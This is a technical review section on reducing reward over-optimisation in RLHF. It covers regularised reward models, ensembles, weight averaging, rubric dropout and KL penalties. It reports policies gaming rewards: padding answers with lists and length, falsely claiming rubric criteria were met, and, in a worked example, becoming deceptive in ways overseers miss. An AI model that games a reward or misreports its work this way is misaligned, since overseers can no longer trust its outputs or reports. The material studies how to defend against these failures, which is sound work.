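A new reward head starts with random weights. Early in training, its errors send arbitrary corrections back through the language model, which can damage features that the model learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to protect those features. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the layer that predicts words, places the reward head beside it, and trains both on

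$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

In the simplest version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ falls as the model gives more probability to the answers that raters chose. Both layers read the same hidden states, so they have to remain useful for producing text as well as scoring it.

The team trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on a large collection of comparisons. They tested the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons from that collection and on two other datasets with different kinds of prompts and answers. They also trained an ensemble as a baseline.

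| Training comparisons | Reward model | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

GRM helped most on unfamiliar data. On both unfamiliar datasets, GRM trained on a tenth of the comparisons beat the standard model trained on all of them. Freezing the language model kept its features intact but lowered accuracy on the original collection to 63.8%, so the features need to change somewhat.

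Accuracy only weakly predicts how a reward model behaves under optimisation, so the team also measured gold scores. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and up to 405 samples per prompt, best-of-$n$ selection reached a gold score of about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the standard model. In reinforcement learning, the standard model's gold score began to fall early while GRM's kept rising. GRM also still performed well when the team flipped a quarter of the training labels.

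These results have two limits. A gold reward model supplied the labels for the optimisation tests, so the data contained no consistent human bias. The ensemble was also small and built from a single pretrained model, which is the weaker way to build one. GRM's gains seem to carry over to a larger model and dataset. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 87.0 on the RewardBench test, compared with 84.7 for a standard reward model with the same base model and data.

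InfoRM, the reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tries to make the hidden states forget things. It passes them through an *information bottleneck*, a layer that produces a compressed representation $S$. Training aims to maximise

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(S;X),$$

where $X$ is the text, $Y$ is the rater's choice and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. In the usual implementation, the layer adds random noise to $S$ and charges a price for every detail that remains readable through it. A detail survives only if it improves the prediction of raters' choices by more than it costs.

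The bottleneck should remove features that hardly matter to the prediction. It would remove the semicolon habit from the earlier example only if semicolons decided too few of the training comparisons to outweigh the penalty for keeping that feature. It would keep the gullible rater's preference for agreement, because agreement predicts that rater's choices very well. The bottleneck filters out what is irrelevant to the overseer's verdict, even if it is relevant to the truth.

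Policies trained on InfoRM's scores consistently did better than policies trained on a standard reward model's when GPT-4 was the judge. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked usually lay far from the starting policy's answers in InfoRM's compressed representation. InfoRM's detector flags an answer if an ordinary answer would have less than a 1% chance of lying that far away, and the same distance can be used to penalise the policy. An exploit that the starting policy already used often, such as mild flattery, would probably not stand out.

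A related method penalises a reward model for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same text. *reWordBench* (2025) found that a reward model trained this way led to better outputs than a standard one, again as judged by a language model.

### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of the $k$ models in an ensemble:

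$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_i\left(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

Suppose that three reward models score three responses as follows, and that $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| B | 1, 2, 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
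| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks B above A because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The minimum ranks A higher, as does the variance penalty for any $\lambda$ above about 0.02. These two cautious rules treat the 6 as a mistake. They will sometimes be wrong, because the 6 may reflect a merit that the other two scores do not capture. But training a policy is effectively a search for overrated answers, so it is reasonable to distrust a lone high score.

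Now suppose that all three reward models learned from the gullible rater, and that C agrees with a user's mistaken belief. C ranks above both other responses under every rule, and its three scores have zero variance. No rule that uses only the three scores can distinguish C from an excellent answer.

The same problem limits the value of adding more models. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. One model's error then has a variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, and averaging twenty-five only to 1.04, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part. Coste and colleagues found diminishing returns in practice too. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

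*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a whole distribution of possible rewards instead of one number. One of its ways to turn this distribution into a reward uses robust optimisation. Imagine an opponent who can shift the distribution towards low rewards but has to pay $\tau$ for each nat of KL divergence. The standard solution to this problem is an effective reward of

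$$-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right].$$

When $\tau$ is very large, the opponent effectively can't change anything and the formula gives the mean. When $\tau$ is close to zero, it gives the minimum. When the rewards vary little compared with $\tau$, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. The three rules are therefore points on one scale of caution. With $\tau=1$, A scores 2.90, B scores 1.78 and C still scores 5.

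### Why two experiments on ensembles disagreed

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ selection. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but leave serious exploits in place. These 2023 experiments still offer the clearest evidence on when an ensemble works.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data.

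With best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 samples, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a typical single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

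During reinforcement learning on noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble's five scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy was trained on the mean score, but to only about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards answers that some of the models overrated, and the variance penalty limited this.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were writing short summaries of Reddit posts, being a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are consistent with their source. For the first two, the reward models learned from human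 preferences. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger reward model and, separately, with the language model PaLM 2.

The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data but often disagreed about which summary was best. The 25 largest Reddit models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they made the same choice only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate the same summaries, so an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning is less diverse than one whose members also differ in pretraining.

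The next table compares a single reward model with two kinds of five-member ensemble, both of which take the mean of their members' scores. The win rates are against the starting policy. The last two columns give the larger judge's scores after reinforcement learning on the assistant task with the smallest reward models. A lower KL weight lets the policy drift further.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 | Score at KL weight 0.05 | Score at KL weight 0.025 |
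|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Members share pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Members differ in pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Ensembles helped throughout, and those whose members had different pretraining helped most. But when the team allowed more drift, the judge's score fell in all three cases, even though training was optimising its own reward more strongly. Scores from PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, showed more of this decline than scores from the judge that was.

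The exploits were easy to see in the outputs. On the assistant task, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly half. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. Summaries trained for factual consistency became short and dropped the numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, except for the lists. Those became common under three of the five members and under the ensemble itself.

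The disagreement is partly due to the different sources of the reward models' errors. In Coste's experiment, the judge had written the labels, so the proxies had no human bias to learn. The flipped labels were random, and five models are unlikely to learn the same error from random mistakes. The experiment therefore tested ensembles mostly on errors they are good at correcting. In Eisenstein's experiment, real preference data contained patterns that all the models could learn and exaggerate, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

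The lists are more surprising because raters had shown no preference for them. They were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. The models appear to have made the same error on answers unlike any in their data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble's estimates tend to reflect uncertainty about close calls but understate it for inputs far from the training data. Gao and colleagues had traced falling gold scores mainly to such inputs.

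Training length also contributed. Coste and colleagues plotted the scores during a single run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each KL weight, which gave the policies more time to find exploits.

The two teams also favoured different rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was best or close to best in most cases and the minimum was generally worse, but the cautious rules did slightly better with their smallest models on Reddit summaries. Coste's main results used even smaller models, with 44 million parameters, and the mean failed when the labels were noisy. Cautious rules seem to help when the individual members are unreliable, and to matter less as the members improve.

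The two experiments agree more about reinforcement learning than their conclusions suggest, since neither found that an ensemble alone was enough. I would not rely on the exact percentages when judging current systems, which use far larger models. But the distinction between independent and shared errors doesn't depend on size, and in Eisenstein's data the gap between reward models with different pretraining did not close as the models grew.

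### Cheaper ways to get an ensemble's benefits

An ensemble of five takes five training runs, and every answer needs five scores. WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the repeated scoring. Developers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model under different conditions and then average their weights, number by number:

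$$\bar\theta=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i.$$

The result is one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the original networks. If the original networks' weights are close together, its score is approximately the mean of their scores. A bias that one of them learned by accident shrinks to about $1/k$ of its strength, but a bias that they all share remains at full strength.

The averaged model gives only one score, so developers can't see where the parents disagreed or apply the minimum or a variance penalty. The parents also have to share a pretrained model, because the weights of independently pretrained networks don't correspond to one another. This excludes the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein's experiment. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that weight averaging makes reward models more reliable on unfamiliar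 data.

Another option is to share most of the network and give it several reward heads. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared one reward model with three heads to an ensemble of three separate models, each with 1.3 billion parameters. The two reached similar gold scores, but the three-headed model needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate model had three. *UMM-RM* also cites a comparison in which ensembles built with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a network's weights, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their heads. This is consistent with diversity being important, since LoRA allows the members to differ in more of the network.

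*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to add an uncertainty measure to an already trained reward model, so that developers can penalise answers whose rewards are uncertain without using an ensemble. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* estimates uncertainty with either an ensemble or a prompted language model. Developers can also distil an ensemble's preferences into a policy, after which they no longer need the ensemble.

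### Choosing a method

The right choice depends on which errors the reward model makes and how much computation the developers can spend.

| Method | Extra cost | What it needs | Errors it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dropout | Almost none; many scoring passes if left on | A dropout rate | Dependence on a few units |
| Batch-wise sum-to-zero | Almost none | A penalty weight | Extreme scores on unfamiliar text |
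| GRM | A second loss during training | The original word-predicting layer | Damage to pretrained features, especially with little data |
| InfoRM | A bottleneck layer | A price for information | Use of features that barely predict the rater's choice |
| Ensemble, shared pretraining | Several training runs and scores | One pretrained model | Accidents of fine-tuning |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | The same, plus any new pretraining | Several pretrained models | Accidents of fine-tuning and pretraining |
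| Weight averaging | Several training runs, one score | One pretrained model | Accidents of fine-tuning |

For developers who can train only one reward model, GRM and the sum-to-zero penalty look like the best places to start. Both require small changes to a single training run, and both have improved policies as well as reward model accuracy. GRM has the clearer advantage when comparisons are scarce. Dropout takes so little to add that there is hardly a reason not to try it, but developers should check its effect on the gold score.

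Developers who can train several reward models should probably build them from different pretrained models before adding more seeds of the same one. Few can pretrain a language model five times, but many pretrained models are publicly available. Those models were trained on much of the same text, so their errors will overlap to some extent. Eisenstein and colleagues nevertheless got a clear benefit from pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed.

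None of these methods can correct a systematic error in the overseer's judgements, and a reward model that generalises better may even learn the error more accurately. If the gold score falls while the members of an ensemble disagree strongly about the answers the policy gives most often, a more cautious rule for combining their scores or more varied members may help. If it falls while they agree, they share the error, and the money is better spent on a different overseer or on new comparisons that include the policy's latest answers.

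Developers can look for shared errors without a gold score by comparing simple properties of the policy's answers, such as length, format and copied text, with those of the answers in the preference data. An unusual value means that the reward model is scoring a kind of text nobody has checked it on, though it doesn't prove that the answers are worse. In Eisenstein's assistant task, searching for list formatting was enough to reveal the change.

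## Dropping grading criteria at random

Some developers do without a learned reward model and have an AI judge mark each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that prompt. One medical rubric, for a question about the age at which children get an elbow injury called nursemaid's elbow, has 16 criteria. They include giving the peak age of 2 to 3 years, leaving out unrelated treatment details, and using the exact phrase "ligament laxity". The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

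$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts the answer on that criterion and 0 if not.

A rubric shows developers what is being rewarded. But it normally stays the same throughout training, and many criteria are stock requirements, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. A policy can satisfy that criterion on every prompt by opening each answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. Each success makes the habit more likely, and the same criterion rewards it again at the next step.

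In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always counts towards the reward.

### How the method works

The team trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares answers to the same prompt. The policy writes 16 answers and the judge marks them all. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean reward of the 16, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

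Rubric Dropout changes only the reward. It draws a mask, in which $m_k$ is 0 for a dropped criterion and 1 for a kept one, and uses

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

The mask drops roughly a fraction $f$ of the criteria but always keeps at least three. All 16 answers in a group share the same mask. With separate masks, an answer could beat the others just because its mask left out the criteria it had failed. Sharing the mask also makes the denominator the same for the whole group, so it cancels out of the advantage.

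The method draws new masks at the next step. Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The judge still marks every criterion in a single call, so dropout needs no extra calls and developers can record the full score during training.

### What the noise does

Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Before the division by $\sigma$, and apart from a constant, the answer's advantage is $u=\sum_k m_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

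$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\,u_{\text{full}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2,$$

where $u_{\text{full}}$ is the value with the full rubric. The average shrinks by the same factor for every answer, which makes no difference once GRPO rescales the group. Only the noise is left.

Suppose that $f=0.5$ and two answers each lead their group by 4 points. The first gets its whole lead from one heavily weighted criterion, so $u$ is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. The average $u$ is 2 for both, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Noisy updates slow learning, so a policy should pick up an advantage on one criterion more slowly than an equal advantage spread over several. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

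They are right to be cautious, because a shortcut that is rewarded half the time is still worth learning. The formula also leaves out the division by $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ depends on the mask. Suppose a group's answers differ on only two criteria, with weights of 10 and 1, and half of the answers meet each one, independently. With the full rubric, the light criterion affects the advantage a tenth as much as the heavy one. With 50% dropout, the mask sometimes leaves only the light criterion, and dividing by a much smaller $\sigma$ then makes its effect about as large as the heavy one's would be. Averaged over all masks, the light criterion counts a little over half as much as the heavy one. So dropout also shifts the reward towards lightly weighted criteria, which might help even if the policy has found nothing to exploit.

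### Criteria that repeat each other

Three of the 16 criteria in the nursemaid's elbow rubric concern the upper age limit. One rewards noting that the injury is less common after age 5 and very rare after 7, another rewards explaining the decline, and the third rewards including a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that gives the same information as the first. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped in only $0.5^3=12.5\%$ of steps. If each step instead drops exactly 8 of the 16 criteria, the figure is 10%. In the remaining steps, at least one of the three still rewards discussing the age limit.

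*Block dropout* removes all three together, so the requirement disappears in 50% of steps. Before training, the team compares the wording of the criteria with a text-embedding model and puts those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.62 in the same block. It splits very large blocks back into single criteria, because the criteria in them tend to share a topic without repeating a requirement.

Overlap between criteria weakens ordinary dropout considerably. When the team replayed masks on saved science answers, dropping half of the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward within a group. The team estimated that block dropout would remove about 30%. Both figures come from just eight prompts.

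### Results with two judges

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini judged responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much, gave the gold score every 20 steps. The test prompts came from HealthBench-Hard, where physicians wrote the criteria, and ResearchQA, which covers research questions.

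Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same test kept rising to 72%. The next table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, after over-optimisation had begun.

| Model and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
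| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The smallest model gained nothing on medicine from dropping half the criteria. In a wider sweep on medicine at 8B, every rate from 20% to 50% did at least slightly better than no dropout, but 60% lowered the score by 0.5 points. The team suspects that the remaining criteria were too few to cover everything that makes an answer good.

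The largest gain from dropout, on science at 8B, was 7 points. Even with dropout, the gold score there fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout raised the peak only slightly, from 67.5 to 69.8 on science and from 31.2 to 31.5 on medicine. Developers who can frequently measure the gold score would therefore benefit from stopping early whether or not they use dropout. Dropout is more useful to those who can't tell where the peak is.

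Dropping criteria did not work simply by slowing training down. The reward on training prompts ended at about the same level with and without dropout, and the gap in gold scores at 8B persisted through two full passes over the data. At step 600 on science, the training judge accepted 89.5% of criteria without dropout and 88.3% with half dropped, while the gold judge accepted 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with half dropped. Acceptance rose most for criteria that required a comparison, from 41.9% to 55.9%. Late in ordinary training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science every answer reached the length limit.

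Every result comes from a single training run except medicine at 4B with 50% dropout, which the team ran twice. The table shows the better run, which scored 26.2. The other scored 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. The two runs differed by more than any medical gain in the table, so each medical result is weak evidence on its own. The 8B science gains are harder to attribute to chance.

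Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of model and domain. The 2.8-point gap, for the 4B model in medicine, compares block dropout with the worse of two ordinary dropout runs. The same block dropout run scored 0.3 points below the better one.

The team also tried giving some criteria more weight instead of dropping any. POW3R, a method from other researchers, raises the weight of criteria on which the judge's verdicts vary most within a group. On medicine at 8B, it scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. This is plausible, but they ran only a simplified version of POW3R, once, and the 1.2-point difference is smaller than the difference between their two runs with identical settings.

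All these gold scores also depend on one AI judge, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias growing during training could distort them.

### A second team's test

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tested Rubric Dropout on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a different training judge, GPT-4.1 mini. They compared it with their own method, which sorts the criteria into broad dimensions such as factual reliability and communication style. It standardises each dimension's score within the group of answers and averages the standardised scores with equal weight. The table gives average test scores over steps 400 to 600.

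| Test | Plain rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Balanced dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Dropout improved all four scores. GPQA Diamond is the most useful check because its questions are multiple-choice with known answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain.

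Ordinary training did much less damage here. On ResearchQA, the late average was within half a point of the peak, whereas Yang's model of the same size had fallen by more than 20 points. The different training judge may be part of the reason. Dropout still added about 2 points even though there was almost no decline to prevent, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from rebalancing the criteria. The balanced method's larger gains on chat and science, where the rubrics were more lopsided, also suggest that rebalancing helps. But equal weights alone are not enough. When Xia and colleagues averaged the dimensions without standardising them first, the chat score dropped to 64.8, below the plain rubric's.

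### Errors that dropout can't reach

Dropout works best against a shortcut that earns its reward from a few criteria. Three other kinds of error survive it.

Dropping criteria at random cannot make up for something important that the rubric leaves out. If no criterion penalises needless length, no subset of the criteria will either. In Xia's data, a single prompt's rubric covered only two to five of the broad dimensions. To fill the gaps, the team added a reward model trained on overall preferences, keeping only the part of its score that the rubric did not already explain. This raised the late chat score to 79.6, compared with 69.5 for the better dropout setting. The reward model alone reached 77.1, so most of the gain came from its broader judgement. Part of the gain may also reflect preferences that the reward model shares with the AI judge used in the chat test.

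The judge may also be too generous on every criterion. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on some criterion and deleted everything that criterion required, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge in Yang's experiments, still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. A mask changes which criteria the policy gets false credit for, but not how readily the judge gives it. The variance formula even favours this kind of error, because an answer that gains a little undeserved credit on every criterion gets a steady signal, just as an answer that is better all round does.

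In an experiment in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy found such a shortcut. It increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still score those answers highly. By step 600, in 41.2% of the groups of eight answers to a prompt, every answer had full marks. An answer with full marks on the whole rubric also has full marks on any part of it, so dropping criteria leaves the scores in such a group tied, and training has no basis for favouring one answer over another.

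Adding up the criteria can itself reward worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and tested it on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral was clear. The model's score on ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, because it could make up for a missed decision with easy extra advice. Grouping the training criteria without rewording them, so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9. The experiment did not include dropout, but dropout preserves the sum on average and so should preserve this incentive. An answer without the referral also goes unpenalised when the mask drops that criterion. Yang and colleagues mention, but haven't tested, a partial remedy of never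 dropping the most important criteria.

Developers can check for the second problem before training by repeating the deletion test on a sample of answers. If the judge still gives credit for missing content on most criteria, they should fix the judge first. Fan and Yoon have the judge give separate scores for whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and they count only the lowest.

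### Varying the judge, its prompt or the list

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on AI judgements guided by written principles, used random criteria earlier. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) drew one principle at random for each comparison of two answers, because this was expected to make the resulting preference model more robust. The preference model learns from all the comparisons before policy training begins, so the policy is still trained against a fixed score.

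Other developers vary the judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that rewrote an AI system's prompt until every explanation began with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored highly. To make this harder, *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, can draw the judge's prompt at random for each call. Within GRPO, this would create the same problem as separate masks, since answers to one prompt could be scored under different instructions. AgentTune can avoid this problem by scoring all the answers in a single call. Varying the judge's prompt helps only if the bias comes from the prompt. If the judge model gives higher scores to certain keywords under every wording, the policy can keep using them.

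Alternating between judge models could address that if the models have different biases. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini would make a poor pair, because if developers used each model half the time, answers with the required content deleted would still keep about 76% of their credit on average.

A more ambitious approach is to rewrite the rubric during training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write research reports, keeps adding rules against exploits as they appear. Unlike dropout, this can add a criterion that the rubric lacked. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such rubrics respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced, and instead simulates exploits to repair the rubric before training. Drastic changes to the rubric can also destabilise the policy, so *AMARIS* (2026), which uses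 a language model to revise the rubric, tells the model to change little or nothing while training is going well.

Fan and Yoon's experiments suggest that the timing of the changes matters as well as the final wording. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with their full method, which revises the criteria and weights in stages, scored 13.0 on HealthBench-Hard. A fresh copy trained on the finished rubric scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the 10.6 from ordinary training with a fixed judge. They ran each version once, so the exact differences may not replicate, but a rubric refined against one policy may not work as well for the next.

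## Keeping the policy close to a trusted model

Ensembles, regularised reward models and rubric dropout are meant to make the reward harder to exploit. Developers can also accept a flawed reward and limit how far training on it moves the policy. The KL penalty does this by lowering the reward as the policy diverges from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations of training from human feedback still use such a penalty in 2026.

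### The penalised objective and its solution

For a given prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the price of each nat of divergence. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

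$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best policy,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and uses $Z$ to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which answers are good. Under that interpretation, an overseer's error is false evidence, and a smaller $\beta$ gives that evidence more weight.

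Suppose 99% of the reference model's answers are honest and receive a reward of 1. The other 1% are deceptive in a way the overseer misses, and receive a reward of 2. The odds of a deceptive answer under the best policy are then $e^{1/\beta}/99$.

| $\beta$ | Deceptive answers | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

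The deceptive share passes one half when $\beta$ falls to about 0.22. The change is abrupt because $\beta$ appears inside an exponential. A developer who halves $\beta$ from 1 sees little change, and so may halve it twice more without expecting trouble.

A more honest reference model helps only modestly. If only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a hundredfold improvement, the crossing point would fall to about 0.11, and the developer could roughly halve $\beta$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty rules out any answer to which the reference model gives zero probability. But a language model normally gives every sequence of words a nonzero probability.

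### How training applies the penalty

There are too many possible answers to compute the divergence exactly, so training estimates it from samples. The policy writes an answer, the policy and the reference model each compute its probability, and training subtracts $\beta$ times the difference in log probability from the reward. If the policy was 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the answer, the difference is 3.0, and with $\beta=0.1$ the reward falls by 0.3. Developers also clip these estimates, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites evidence that such details can affect training stability.

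The KL penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so it is heavy for answers the reference model would seldom give and light for answers the policy has stopped giving. If a policy dropped answers that made up half of the reference model's probability and kept the rest in proportion, the penalty would be only 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore does more to prevent strange answers than to preserve variety.

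### Sampling from the best trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*, a stricter way to stay near trusted behaviour, which MIRI introduced in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser ranks the actions a trusted source might take by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Developers could approximate this with a language model by drawing 1,000 answers from the reference model and picking at random from the 100 highest-scoring ones, which corresponds to $q=0.1$.

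This makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If each action $a$ has a hidden cost $c(a)\geq 0$ that the score leaves out, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c]\;\leq\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c].$$

Sampling from the top 10% therefore causes, on average, at most ten times as much hidden harm as trusted behaviour does. This bound holds even when nobody knows what the hidden harms are, and no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

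The guarantee is useful only if the trusted model rarely does anything harmful that the score doesn't capture. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to list some failures in a reward but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The gullible rater from the start of the report is a counterexample. If 10% of the trusted model's answers agree with a user's mistake and the rater scores them highest, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ returns only those answers.

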